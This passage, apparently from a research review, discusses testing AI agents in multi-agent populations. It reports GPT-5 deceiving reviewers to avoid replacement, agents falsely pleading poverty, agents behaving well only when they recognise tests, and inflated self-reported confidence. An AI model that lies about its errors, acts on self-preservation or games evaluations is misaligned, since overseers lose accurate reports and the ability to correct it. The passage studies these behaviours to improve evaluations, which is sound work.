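The team members probably didn't fall short because of strategic adjustment, since they shared a goal and had no rewards of their own to protect. The coders probably didn't imitate each other directly either, because they couldn't talk to each other. Their narrow jobs are a more plausible cause. But the study didn't give a single agent the eight parts of the job one at a time, with the same narrow instructions as the coders. If such an agent also missed the sepsis cases, the cause would be how the work was divided, and other agents would matter only because they are the usual reason for dividing it. Tests on models from other companies would also help, since all five models came from Anthropic.

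A defender of the disposition account could say that every coder had the same disposition throughout, which was to do the assigned job and not interfere with the rest. This is often a good trait, and Baier's babysitter was untrustworthy because she lacked it. A coder with this disposition writes a careful program when assigned the whole program, but several such coders produce a dangerous one together when none of them is assigned to consider the patients.

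A model's behavior can also depend on whether it is dealing with another AI or a person. In a small 2026 experiment, GPT-5 played the leader of an AI team at an analytics firm. It had wrongly cleared a warning, and admitting this might lead to its replacement or a smaller role. A reviewer would accept its report without an audit. GPT-5 misled the reviewer in 94% of runs when the reviewer was another AI system and in 56% when the reviewer was a person.

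To test whether GPT-5 lied more to an AI reviewer because it thought an AI would be easier to fool, the experimenter kept the AI reviewer and added a director who had ordered the review but took no part in it. GPT-5 lied in 45 of 50 runs when the director was an AI and in 29 of 50 when the director was human, even though the same kind of AI system read the report in both cases. The rate with a human director was about the same as when the reviewer was human.

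This is difficult to explain as strategy, unless GPT-5 disbelieved what it was told about the audit. Imitation doesn't explain it either, since the model had no examples of lying to copy. The remaining explanation is sensitivity to context, which needn't be superficial. GPT-5 may have acted on something like the view that deceiving a person is worse than deceiving a machine. If so, its behavior follows a fairly consistent pattern that a test with human reviewers would miss. An operator who linked several such agents together, with no person involved, would get less honest reports than that test had suggested.

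The experiment's usable results cover only GPT-5, in two similar situations that both gave it a reason to protect itself. Another model classified the lies. Newer models recognised the situations as tests too often to give usable results. The finding may apply only to GPT-5, or only to cases where honesty threatens the agent's own position.

### Following the others

Social influence is harder to isolate, because agents that observe each other usually affect each other's results as well. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports an experiment in which agents observe each other but mostly don't affect each other's results. Four agents running on one model assess the same loan application in turn, in the roles of consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager. Each agent sees the earlier assessments, and the last one makes the decision. The researchers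 put 5,760 invented applications through this process and changed only the order of the roles.

With Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the share of applications approved ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% across the 24 possible orders, a difference of 59 percentage points. For the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, the range was about 22 points, from 71.5% to 93.2%. Across eight orders with Qwen 2.5 72B, the range was about 21 points. These figures come from the full results in the appendix, but elsewhere the paper gives narrower ranges, from 67% to over 95% for the small model and 14 points for 70-billion-parameter models, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

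*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* attributes the differences to the first agent, whose assessment is supposed to frame the case for every agent after it. But changing the order can also change which agent comes last and makes the decision. If a cautious risk manager decides in one order and a generous consumer advocate in another, approval rates could differ even if both ignored the other agents. A fairer comparison would keep the last role fixed and rearrange the other three. The 24 orders already contain the data for this, since they include six arrangements for each final role.

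The paper's figures on agreement have a similar problem. Agents running on the larger models agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier mistake. Agents running on the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of mistakes. The researchers interpret this as a cascade, in which later agents defer to earlier ones. But copies of a capable model might agree because they would all reach the same judgment alone. Measuring deference would require knowing how often the same four roles agree when they can't see each other's answers.

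Preventing the agents from seeing each other's work solves only part of the problem. When four roles assessed applications separately and a fifth agent made the decision, all running on Llama 3.2 3B, the order no longer mattered. But the system approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. With Llama 3.1 70B, the same arrangement still distinguished good risks from bad ones, approving 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. An evaluator who tested one arrangement would therefore know little about the other.

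*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment, in which ten agents lived together for 15 days in each of five simulated towns. The agents could talk, trade, write, propose laws and vote on them. They could also punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings, although their rules prohibited this. Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth combined models from different companies, with two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Gemini agents and three Grok agents. The table gives the percentage of each model's actions that broke these rules.

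| Model | Town with one model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call these changes **normative drift**, in which agents move towards the norms of those around them. On this reading, the Grok agents behaved better because their neighbours did, and the Claude agents behaved slightly worse for the same reason. But the Claude agents committed only three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, which is too few to show that Claude's tendencies changed.

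The Grok result is much larger but has other possible causes. All ten agents in the Grok town died within four days, so its figure comes from a short and unusually violent period. If some of the violence was retaliation, Grok agents might have committed less of it in the mixed town because fewer neighbours attacked them. They would then have been adjusting strategically or reacting to being hit, without any change in what they regarded as normal. To isolate social influence, a researcher could let agents read about violence in another town that had no effect on theirs.

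Even within the mixed town, agents running on the same model behaved very differently. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, while the third committed three. Their roles, neighbours and early experiences may explain the difference, but three agents are too few to tell which of these mattered.

The all-Claude town had no violence or theft but the most confirmed deception. Credit records showed 18 cases in which agents asked for help while falsely claiming to have no credits left. In the mixed town, the researchers confirmed 12 deceptions, none of them by Claude agents. If the two Claude agents there had lied as often as those in the all-Claude town, we would expect three or four cases. Because the counts are small and the detection incomplete, this is only weak evidence that mixed company could make a model more honest even while its other conduct stayed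 the same or got slightly worse.

These figures come from one representative run of each town. The researchers repeated the runs and say the overall outcomes were similar, but they make no statistical claims about the models. They also chose cheaper models rather than each company's strongest.

Akkil and colleagues argue that certifying a model in isolation is at best incomplete, because a model that is safe by itself may become unsafe among models from other companies. They recommend testing models in representative mixtures. Their experiment gives this only limited support. They never compared a model alone with the same model in company, since even their single-model towns held ten copies. And the only model that committed no violence or theft among its own copies committed almost none in the mixed town. The sepsis result is better evidence that a model can do well alone and badly in a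 group, although that group contained only copies of the same model.

The simulated towns do support the more modest claim that results from one population may not carry over to another. The error can go in either direction. A certificate based on the Grok town would have predicted about ten times as many violations as Grok agents committed in the mixed town.

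## What a test shows when the tested agent acts strategically

Developers test an agent because they expect it to behave much the same way once deployed. A test can mislead them if it includes the wrong partners, as the all-Grok town would have, or if the agent behaves well only because a bad result would keep it from being deployed.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that one test record can fit several strategies that agree during the test and diverge afterwards. More observations of the same kind don't show which one the agent is following. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a current concern, reporting that models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated and warning that dangerous tendencies could go undetected until a model is in use.

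*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple game to work out what an evaluator can still conclude from tests. A company has built a coding assistant and wants to know whether it will write code with security holes. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it sees no failure, uses the assistant 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, here meaning that the assistant would prefer to write insecure code once in use. The assistant need not have real desires, as long as it behaves as if pursuing a goal. In this game, an aligned assistant never writes insecure code.

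### A fixed failure rate

Suppose an assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned before it is tested on 1,000 tasks. An aligned assistant always passes, while a misaligned one fails each task independently with probability 1%, so it passes all of them with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If the assistant passes every task, the odds that it is misaligned fall from even to less than 1 to 20,000.

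This calculation requires the company to know the failure rate. If the rate were 0.1%, a misaligned assistant would pass 37% of the time, and a pass would lower the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%.

The calculation also assumes that the rate is the same in tests and in use. If a strategic assistant can tell the two apart, its rate can differ between them. A misaligned assistant then passes as surely as an aligned one, so the probability of misalignment stays at 50% however many tests the company runs. A pass still shows that the assistant can write secure code, but not that it will do so in use.

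### The bound when tests and use look alike

Now suppose the assistant can't tell tests from use and remembers nothing from one task to the next. Whatever its failure rate x is, it has to be the same in both. The assistant passes with probability (1 − x)^1000 and then fails 10,000x times on average, so the expected number of failures in use is

10,000x(1 − x)^1000.

| Failure rate (x) | Chance of passing | Failures in use after a pass | Expected failures in use |
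|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 30 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

A higher rate does more damage after a pass but makes a pass less likely. To find the worst rate for the company, set the derivative of x(1 − x)^1000 to zero:

(1 − x)^1000 − 1,000x(1 − x)^999 = 0.

The expected number of failures is highest, at about 3.7, when the rate x is 1/1,001. With n tests and m uses, this maximum is close to m/(2.72n), so it is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tests. Running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 would reduce it to about 0.37.

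The company can calculate this bound without knowing what the assistant wants. Kovařík and colleagues ask which rate a misaligned assistant would choose. They give it a payoff of 1 for each failure in use, u for each task it does properly in use, and 0 if the company never uses it. In the case they work through, u is 0, so the assistant's expected payoff is the expected number of failures, and it chooses the rate that is worst for the company. At that rate, it passes the test 37% of the time and then causes about 10 failures.

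The general formula shows how sensitive this result is to u. If u is −0.01, the assistant would slightly prefer staying out of use to working properly. It then fails about 1.1% of the time and almost never passes. If u is +0.01, it never fails, because it would lose more by being kept out of use than it could gain from occasional misbehaviour. The tests would never expose this assistant as misaligned, but it would also do no harm.

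### What the figure of 3.7 means

The bound covers the whole procedure, including cases in which the tests keep a misaligned assistant out of use, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that has just passed. An assistant with a 1% failure rate that passes by luck will cause about 100 failures. Such luck is rare, so a company that initially put the probability of misalignment at 50% can expect at most about 2.8 failures after a pass, whatever the assistant's failure rate. If it had put the probability at 99%, it could expect up to 26, so the prior still matters when deciding about a particular assistant.

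The bound also counts every failure equally. An opportunist might misbehave only when a great deal is at stake, in one task in 100,000. It would pass the test 99% of the time and cause 0.1 failures on average, well within the bound, but a single failure could ruin the client. Counting failures therefore suits Järviniemi's average standard of trustworthiness better than his worst-case one. A client who cares about the worst case would have to test the rare, important tasks separately and in large numbers.

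Real assistants also make honest mistakes. An aligned assistant that makes one mistake in every 1,000 tasks has only a 37% chance of passing, the same as the misaligned assistant with u = 0, and causes the same 10 failures afterwards. On the population account, the two are equally trustworthy for this work if their failures are equally harmful. On the disposition account, only the aligned one can be trustworthy, but the company can't tell from the test record which one that is.

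### Uses unlike any test

Tests rarely match real use completely. Suppose 1% of the uses, or 100 tasks, are of a kind that never occurs in a test. The worst case for the company is now an assistant that does everything else properly and fails all 100. It is certain to pass, and more tests of the same kind would not change that.

Kovařík and colleagues find the same problem in a model where the assistant can sometimes tell for certain whether a task is a test or real. If it is likely enough to recognize real tasks, a misaligned assistant may behave perfectly in every test, which makes testing entirely uninformative. If it can sometimes recognize tests but never real tasks, testing can still help. Suppose it recognizes 900 of the 1,000 tests and the other 100 look just like real use. Only those 100 limit how high its failure rate in use could be, so the bound rises from 3.7 to about 37. The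 company can lower it again by running more tests that match real use.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) gives a more general condition for exposing a misaligned agent that would rather not be deployed than behave well. If everything the agent might observe in deployment also occurs in tests with some minimum probability, enough tests will almost certainly expose the agent, even if some observations are strong evidence of a test or of deployment. The guarantee fails if some observations occur only in deployment.

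The bound also depends on how well the company recognises failures. If its checks catch only one failure in ten, the bound rises to about 37. If they never catch a certain kind of harm, the tests put no limit on it. Kovařík and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from the simple game that a large enough set of tests can make harm as small as we like.

### What this means for the two definitions

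A test can limit harmful conduct without revealing whether the agent is misaligned. Two misaligned assistants can both be certain to pass and still behave differently in real use. The first wants to stay deployed and can't tell tests from real use, so it never fails. The second can tell them apart and fails in all 10,000 uses. A pass leaves the probability of misalignment at 50% in both cases, even though only the second assistant does harm. Learning only that its assistant is misaligned wouldn't tell the company which of the two it had, so it needs to know how closely the tests match real use. This supports defining trustworthiness by expected conduct, as the population account does.

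But a bound on conduct no longer holds when the conditions of use differ from those of the test, even if the agent doesn't recognise the test. The strategic reporting agent, for instance, stops being accurate once enough of its neighbours inflate their reports. Knowledge of an agent's motives, which the disposition account requires, can carry over to new conditions, so it is most valuable where testers can't reproduce the conditions of use, including the other agents.

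Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, find a similar contrast between handing an agent every decision and handing it only some. A person who is unsure what the agent believes and wants needs near-perfect alignment to hand over any decision that might arise. This means that if she learned the agent's beliefs and aims, she would share its preferences between the available acts. She can accept much more misalignment if she hands over only one kind of decision. For example, people let financial advisers invest their savings despite fees they would rather not pay. An adviser who earns 7% and takes 1% is a good choice to invest for someone who would earn 4% alone, but a poor choice to set advisers' fees.

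Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent may face decisions that its client would not have faced. An agent that can negotiate with thousands of sellers at once creates situations that a person shopping alone never meets. Its record on the client's old problems is then weaker evidence of how it will act, even if its aims are the same.

### When using a misaligned agent pays

In the model by Chen and colleagues, a client can sometimes do better by using a misaligned agent than by rejecting it. The agent can't tell whether it is being tested or used. The client gains G if the agent acts well in use and loses 1 if it acts badly. A misaligned agent gains R by acting badly and loses 1 by acting well. Both get 0 if the client doesn't use the agent.

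Suppose G is 1 and R is 4. The client benefits from any agent that acts well more than 50% of the time, and the misaligned agent benefits from being used if it acts well less than 80% of the time, so both benefit when it acts well between 50% and 80% of the time.

A client who demands a perfect record over many tests will reject nearly every misaligned agent and gain nothing from them. If half of the agents are misaligned, the client gains 0.5 on average. Now suppose the client runs a large number of tests and sets the pass mark for good conduct slightly below 80%. A misaligned agent does best by acting well just often enough to pass, and it acts well at the same rate in use. The client gains about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from each misaligned agent, which raises the average to 0.8.

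The client must commit to the rule in advance to get this result. A client free to reconsider would use an agent that acted well nearly 80% of the time even if it narrowly failed the tests, so the agent would have less reason to behave well. Without commitment, the client can't average more than 0.5 in this example.

The lenient rule is also wrong for tasks in which bad conduct is very harmful. If G is only 0.1, the client needs the agent to act well at least 91% of the time. This agent won't accept a requirement above 80%, so the client should try to screen it out.

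### Limiting what the AI can influence

The client in that model learns something from the tests. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) instead considers a user who can check only whether an AI's advice agrees with existing data. A misaligned AI can always pass this check.

Suppose a doctor knows that 30% of patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. Treating a patient is worth 1 if they need it and -1 if they don't, and not treating is worth 0. Without more information, the doctor would treat nobody. The doctor can let an AI use another attribute of the patients, such as the timing of their irregular heartbeats, and ask the AI how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. The AI's answer has to be consistent with the known rate of 30%. An aligned AI tells the truth, while a misaligned one gives whichever consistent answer does the most harm.

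Let the attribute single out a share q of patients, up to 30%. At best, all of them need treatment and the AI says so, which is worth q. At worst, none of them needs it and the AI says they all do, which costs q. If the AI is misaligned with probability α, consulting it is worth

(1 − α)q − αq = (1 − 2α)q.

This is positive when α is below 1/2, so the doctor should then choose an attribute that singles out the full 30%. When α is above 1/2, the doctor should give the AI no attribute to use. A doctor who refuses to risk mistreating more than 10% of patients can choose an attribute that singles out only 10%. The AI can't get the others treated, because claiming that at least half of them need treatment would contradict the 30% figure.

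The user faces a worse trade-off when the existing data are less decisive. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute splits them into groups of 40% and 60%. A misaligned AI can say that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. This matches the known total, since two thirds of 60% is 40%. If everyone in the smaller group actually needs treatment and nobody else does, the doctor treats only the 60% who don't need it. The worst case is now −0.6, and the best is 0.4. The doctor should accept this risk only if α is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2, the doctor does better to use an attribute that singles out just under 20% of patients, and above 1/2, to ignore the AI.

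These thresholds favor the AI because the best case assumes that the attribute predicts need perfectly. If the attribute were unrelated to need, an honest AI would be useless, but a dishonest one could still persuade the doctor to treat a group in which only 30% need treatment, for an average loss of 0.4 per patient treated. A user who doubts that the attribute predicts need should therefore require more confidence that the AI is aligned. Limiting the share of cases the AI can influence protects the user whether or not the attribute predicts need.

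### When the agent reports its own confidence

Users may also rely on an agent's statement of how likely it is to succeed. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies what happens to such statements when the agent earns a fee for every task it gets.

In the paper's numerical example, a user can do each task herself for a net gain of 0.5, or pay an agent 0.1 to attempt it. Success is worth 1, so delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60%. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. The agent knows whether the task is easy and reports either high or low confidence. Honest agents tell the truth, while strategic agents try to maximise their fees over two rounds. If the user does the task herself, she doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded.

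Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents don't report honestly in equilibrium. If the user believed that they did, she would blame bad luck for any failure that followed a report of high confidence. A strategic agent could then report high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation for honesty. A good reputation can make this worse, because when the user trusts the agent enough to forgive one failure, the agent does best to report high confidence every time.

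The researchers then put gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in the agent's place. They told it that it was a strategic agent that should maximise its fees, and gave it its probability of success. It reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. On real mathematics questions, it had to estimate its own chances. Of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 87% were correct outside the game and 74% inside it. Because the prompt assigned the model its aim, these results show how it acts on that aim, but not how many commercial agents share it.

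Suppose half of the agents are able, so that half of the tasks are easy. With honest agents, a high report means an 85% chance of success. With agents that exaggerate as gpt-oss-120b did, only 64% of high reports concern easy tasks, so the chance of success after a high report is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.64, or just under 60%. The user should then do every task herself. Knowing exactly how much the agents exaggerate doesn't help her, because she still can't tell which high reports are true.

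Arghal and colleagues estimate that, averaged over the beliefs they tested, the model's reporting destroys 68% of what a trusting user could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew the reporting rule and responded optimally could recover only 29% of that loss. They conclude that a user who faces only strategic agents shouldn't delegate unless more than 64% of them are able. Such a user should therefore look for evidence of how often the agents succeed and give less weight to the confidence they report.

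She might also change what she pays for, although the game doesn't allow this. Paying only for success wouldn't be enough, because a false high report on a hard task would still earn the agent 15% of the fee on average, while a low report would earn nothing. If the agent also owed her 18% of the fee for each failure, exaggerating would no longer be profitable in a single round.

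## Testing an agent against a range of populations

The reporting agent always passes a test that includes only accurate partners. To find out when it would inflate its figures, a developer has to run the same test in several populations and plot the agent's **response curve**, which shows how its rate of good conduct varies with the make-up of the population.

### Estimating the curve

The procedure has five steps:

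1. Choose the other agents, which can be commercial models or simple scripts that always act the same way.
2. Vary their shares, from none of a given kind to nothing else.
3. Keep the task, payoffs and instructions the same, along with what the agent can find out about its partners.
4. Measure the agent's own conduct in each population, over enough runs to tell a real change from chance.
5. Report the average, the worst result and any share at which conduct changes sharply.

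Chen's *Institutional Red-Teaming* did the reverse, changing a rule while keeping the agents the same. The information in step 3 matters because even a strategic agent would produce a flat curve if it couldn't learn that the tester had changed q, the share that inflates.

With five values of q, the reporting example gives these results:

| Share that inflates (q) | Value of inflating (9q − 6) | The agent's report |
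|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | Accurate |
| 0.25 | −3.75 | Accurate |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | Accurate |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Inflated |
| 1 | 3 | Inflated |

The agent is accurate in three of the five populations, so its average is 60% and its worst result is 0%. The average is useful only if the five populations are about equally likely. An operator who is sure that q will stay below 0.5 can expect accurate reports every time.

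The agent's conduct changes somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75, and the developer can narrow this range by testing its midpoint. The agent is accurate at 0.625 and inflates at 0.6875, so two more tests narrow the range to about 6 percentage points. Each further test halves it.

Repeatedly halving the range of populations to find where an agent's conduct changes works only if it changes once. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports an experiment that mixed language-model agents with agents that chose at random. A measure of how persistently agents cooperated was 0.58 with language models alone, rose to 0.65 when 40% of the agents were random, and fell to 0.52 when 90% were. A tester who tried only the two extremes would have missed the peak, so it is safer to start by testing evenly spaced proportions.

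Real agents also vary from run to run. If an agent inflates no reports in 300 runs, the tester can be 95% confident only that it would do so in less than about 1% of runs with that population.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sweep of this kind as a test before release. The researchers asked three models to write strategies for games in which individual and group interests conflict. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group, and the model then turned each strategy into code. The researchers formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 strategies, varied the selfish share, and sampled 200 groups for each mix. They say that a model's group-minded strategies should at least produce good results when they are in the majority, and that ideally results should worsen gradually as the selfish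 share grows.

Running code takes little compute, so the test can use groups of 256. But the code is a plan the model wrote in advance, and the model might act differently after reading a partner's message. The sweep also measures the whole group's payoff, which can fall because there are more selfish agents, even if the others behave as before. To get a response curve, the developer would also need to record how often the group-minded strategies cooperate in each mix.

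### How many populations there are

The reporting example needs only one axis because partners can do only two things. Suppose instead that the tested agent will work with nine others, each running on one of five models. To count the possible mixes, picture the nine agents in a row, sorted by model, with four dividers between the models. Each mix corresponds to a choice of which 4 of the 13 places hold dividers, so there are

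(13 × 12 × 11 × 10)/(4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 715.

At 300 runs per mix, full coverage takes 214,500 runs. A sixth model raises the number of mixes to 2,002. These counts ignore which agent has which job. If that matters, as it may have in the loan experiment where the order of roles changed the approval rate, five models in nine positions give 5⁹ = 1,953,125 arrangements to test. Ignoring positions shrinks the count a lot even in small cases. In a 2018 example from *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, with six players and three strategies, it cuts a table from 729 cells to 28.

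Random sampling is the simplest way to reduce the amount of testing. If a tester draws each mix in proportion to how often it is likely to occur in use, the average over the sample estimates the agent's expected conduct, however many mixes are possible. Sampling is much worse at finding rare failures. Suppose the tester tries 100 of the 715 mixes, chosen at random. The chance of missing every mix in which the agent behaves badly is below 1% if there are 36 of them, but 86% if there is only one.

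Another option is to keep the agent of interest separate and group the others into blocks, a method described in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024). If the nine other agents form three blocks of three, and each block runs on one model, only 35 mixes remain. Wellman and colleagues report that the method was reasonably accurate for a range of games, including market games with up to 216 agents, but in the worst case the error can be arbitrarily large.

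Blocks can't show the effect of one unusual partner. In the collective-risk study, replacing one of six Gemini players with Qwen made most groups fail. Huynh and colleagues found this by testing every pair of models in every possible split. Those tests cover 55 of the 210 ways to fill six seats from five models, including single-model groups but no groups with three or more models.

### Searching for bad mixes

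A tester who cares most about the worst case can search for it. A genetic algorithm starts with random test cases, keeps those in which the agents do worst, then combines and alters them to make the next set. Gross, Betten and Spieker applied this to teams of simple trained agents in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each agent had learned to estimate the team's future reward. If one agent estimates 100 and its teammate estimates 20, they may be about to fail to coordinate, so the researchers ran only the cases with a large gap between estimates. In most of the configurations they tried, the search found failures better with this filter than without it.

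Gross and colleagues searched over starting positions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a similar search over settings, repeatedly altering the ones where a fixed agent does much worse than it could. A search over populations could work the same way, swapping one or two partners at a time and keeping the mixes with the worst conduct. But language models don't come with reward estimates to compare. Asking them for estimates may not help, since several models in the collective-risk study correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff but didn't act on it.

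A tester can also train a partner to expose an agent's weaknesses. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a fixed agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner trained this way. The method looks for partners that still act rationally, because almost any agent will fail beside one that ruins a shared task on purpose.

A search that finds a bad mix of agents proves that the mix exists, but not that anyone will ever deploy it. A search may also find no bad mix just because it was too short. A report should therefore give the worst mix found, how long the search lasted and how likely that mix is in practice.

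### Which populations are likely to last

Empirical game analysis helps with that last question. Wellman and colleagues describe the basic method, in which an analyst chooses a set of strategies, simulates the combinations, enters each strategy's average payoff in a table, and solves the table like any other game. The simulations supply payoffs that a theorist would otherwise have to assume.

In the researchers' example, three bidders compete in a series of auctions. Each bids 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item is worth to it. Since it doesn't matter which bidder does what, there are ten combinations, and they simulated each one 10,000 times. If all three bid 30%, each gains 51.5 on average. A bidder that alone switches to 50% gains 44.2, and one that switches to 70% gains 28.9, so all three bidding 30% is an equilibrium.

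Checking whether a mix of models is an equilibrium can take far fewer simulations than filling the whole table. Suppose ten agents all run on the same one of five models. To find out whether any operator would gain by switching, an analyst needs to simulate only five of the 1,001 possible mixes, the current one and the four in which one agent uses a different model. Finding an equilibrium usually takes more work than checking one.

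Analysts have begun to apply the method to AI agents. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses simulated pairings to study collusion between algorithms. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) takes payoffs from games between strategies written by recent models and simulates which strategies spread. With Claude 4.6 and the default prompt, cooperative strategies had higher average payoffs than aggressive ones against both cooperative opponents (2.98 versus 1.89) and aggressive opponents (1.89 versus 1.00). When the simulations began with equal numbers of each kind and no errors, cooperation was the most common outcome for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

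Willis and colleagues got a bleaker result in games with many players. When simulated users copied whoever earned more, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and poor. One likely reason is that players get back less of their own contribution in a larger group. In their public goods game, a player who contributes gives up 1 and adds 2 to a fund that everyone shares equally, so the contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. A developer who tested its agent only in pairs might therefore wrongly expect a market of many agents to be cooperative.

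An equilibrium is based on the operators' payoffs, so the table needs a separate column for the client's losses. The equilibrium also depends on which strategies the analyst included, and a new model can change it. The method is better for choosing which populations to test most than for ruling any out.

### The alert-triage study

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tried to predict how a group of agents would respond to bad agents before any joined it. Their agents all run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and act as security monitors. An alert reports that data left the company's network after a change in permissions, and each agent must escalate the alert to a person or dismiss it.

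Twelve agents consider the same alert in every round. They meet in random pairs, and each agent chooses before seeing its partner's choice. Under the scoring in the prompt, matching earns 100 points and differing loses 50. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. After 15 rounds, the researchers replace some of the agents with adversaries that always dismiss the alert.

The alert has six versions, with increasingly strong evidence that the transfer was harmless. The middle two differ only in whether a minor log entry is still missing or has arrived late. Agents judging alone dismissed the alert more often when the entry was missing (39%) than when it had arrived (34%). Groups without adversaries showed the reverse order, at about 26% when it was missing and 54% when it had arrived. Converting the lone agents' figures to the groups' slightly different settings gives about 36% and 25%,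 so the order still reverses.

An audit of one agent misses the feedback between agents. An agent that remembers more dismissals is more likely to dismiss the next alert, and its partners then remember that dismissal too. Showing a lone agent invented histories didn't solve this problem. For the alert with the complete log, a prediction based on such histories overestimated the group's dismissal rate by 18 percentage points. At both ends of the scale, where the evidence was clear, groups settled near the choice a lone agent preferred.

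Magistrali and Shani therefore used records of the group itself, taken while every agent was honest. For each number d of dismissals in an agent's memory, they averaged its probability of dismissing the alert next time. With the log entry missing, this gave the following response:

| Dismissals among the last five partners (d) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of dismissing, g(d) | 21% | 22% | 27% | 35% | 49% | 66% |

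Now suppose k of the N agents are adversaries and the honest ones dismiss at rate m. An honest agent has N − 1 possible partners, so the probability that a remembered partner dismissed is

φ = (k + (N − k − 1)m)/(N − 1).

If the five memories are independent, φ determines how likely each value of d is. Averaging g(d) over those values gives the rate at which honest agents will dismiss next. The forecast is the rate that reproduces itself:

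m = Σ [5!/(d!(5 − d)!)] φᵈ(1 − φ)⁵⁻ᵈ g(d).

With the figures in the table, m is about 24% when there are no adversaries. If six of the twelve agents are adversaries, φ becomes (6 + 5m)/11 and m rises to about 48%.

The main tests used the alert with the complete log. A slightly simpler version of the formula forecast dismissal rates of 59.9% for groups with 2 adversaries, 65.4% for those with 4 and 68.0% for those with 5. The observed rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%. The researchers then used the response measured in groups of 12 to forecast results for larger groups.

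| Agents | Adversaries | Forecast dismissal rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 53.7% | 52.7% |
| 24 | 8 | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| 24 | 12 | 71.0% | 68.1% |
| 48 | 0 | 53.7% | 53.0% |
| 48 | 16 | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| 48 | 24 | 70.7% | 67.4% |

All the forecasts were within the 5-point tolerance the researchers had set. That standard was lenient, since guessing 65% every time would also have passed the three tests with 2, 4 and 5 adversaries. The forecasts for larger groups were all too high, and across these and further tests with 12 agents, 8 of 12 results fell below the model's range for chance variation. Still, the records were informative, since the average error across ten tests with varying numbers of agents and adversaries was about 2 points, compared with 8 for a forecast that ignored the adversaries.

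The model's forecasts were less accurate for the alert with the missing entry. With six adversaries, it predicted that honest agents would dismiss this alert 43% of the time at the end of a 5-round attack and 48% at the end of a 30-round attack. The actual rates were 58% and 60%, so an operator relying on the forecasts would have underestimated the danger.

The measured response also indicates whether a group has a tipping point. With the complete log, one more remembered dismissal raised an agent's probability of dismissing by at most 18 percentage points. Each agent has five memories, so a 1-point rise in its partners' dismissal rate can raise its own by at most about 0.9 points. A disturbance therefore shrinks as it spreads through the group, and the group settles at a single dismissal rate. In the reporting example, by contrast, conduct switches at 2/3, and the population can settle at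 either extreme.

The true value could be just over 1 rather than 0.9, but the groups did recover as the model implies. When the researchers replaced six adversaries with honest agents, average dismissals returned to about their earlier level, whether the attack had lasted 5 rounds or 30.

The agents were much harder to sway when they had a clear rule than when they had to make a borderline judgment. In another test, the prompt forbade dismissing any alert that was missing a required record. Lone agents broke the rule less than 0.2% of the time, and honest agents in a group with six silent adversaries broke it about 1% of the time. When the adversaries added a persuasive argument, the rate rose to about 5%. The model had forecast 1%, because it includes the number of dismissals but not the reasons given for them.

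In one comparison with six adversaries, showing agents each other's reasons reduced the rise in dismissals from 14 points to 3. But the agents that could read the reasons also dismissed more often when there was no attack, 62% of the time compared with 56%.

These results come from one small model whose prompt told it to conform. The alert in the main tests was also borderline, so dismissing it wasn't clearly wrong. Models from three other families hardly varied their answers to these alerts, so the researchers couldn't test whether the method works on those models. The finding that testing agents alone can give a misleading picture of a group is more secure than the finding that the forecasts are accurate.

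### Measuring the components instead

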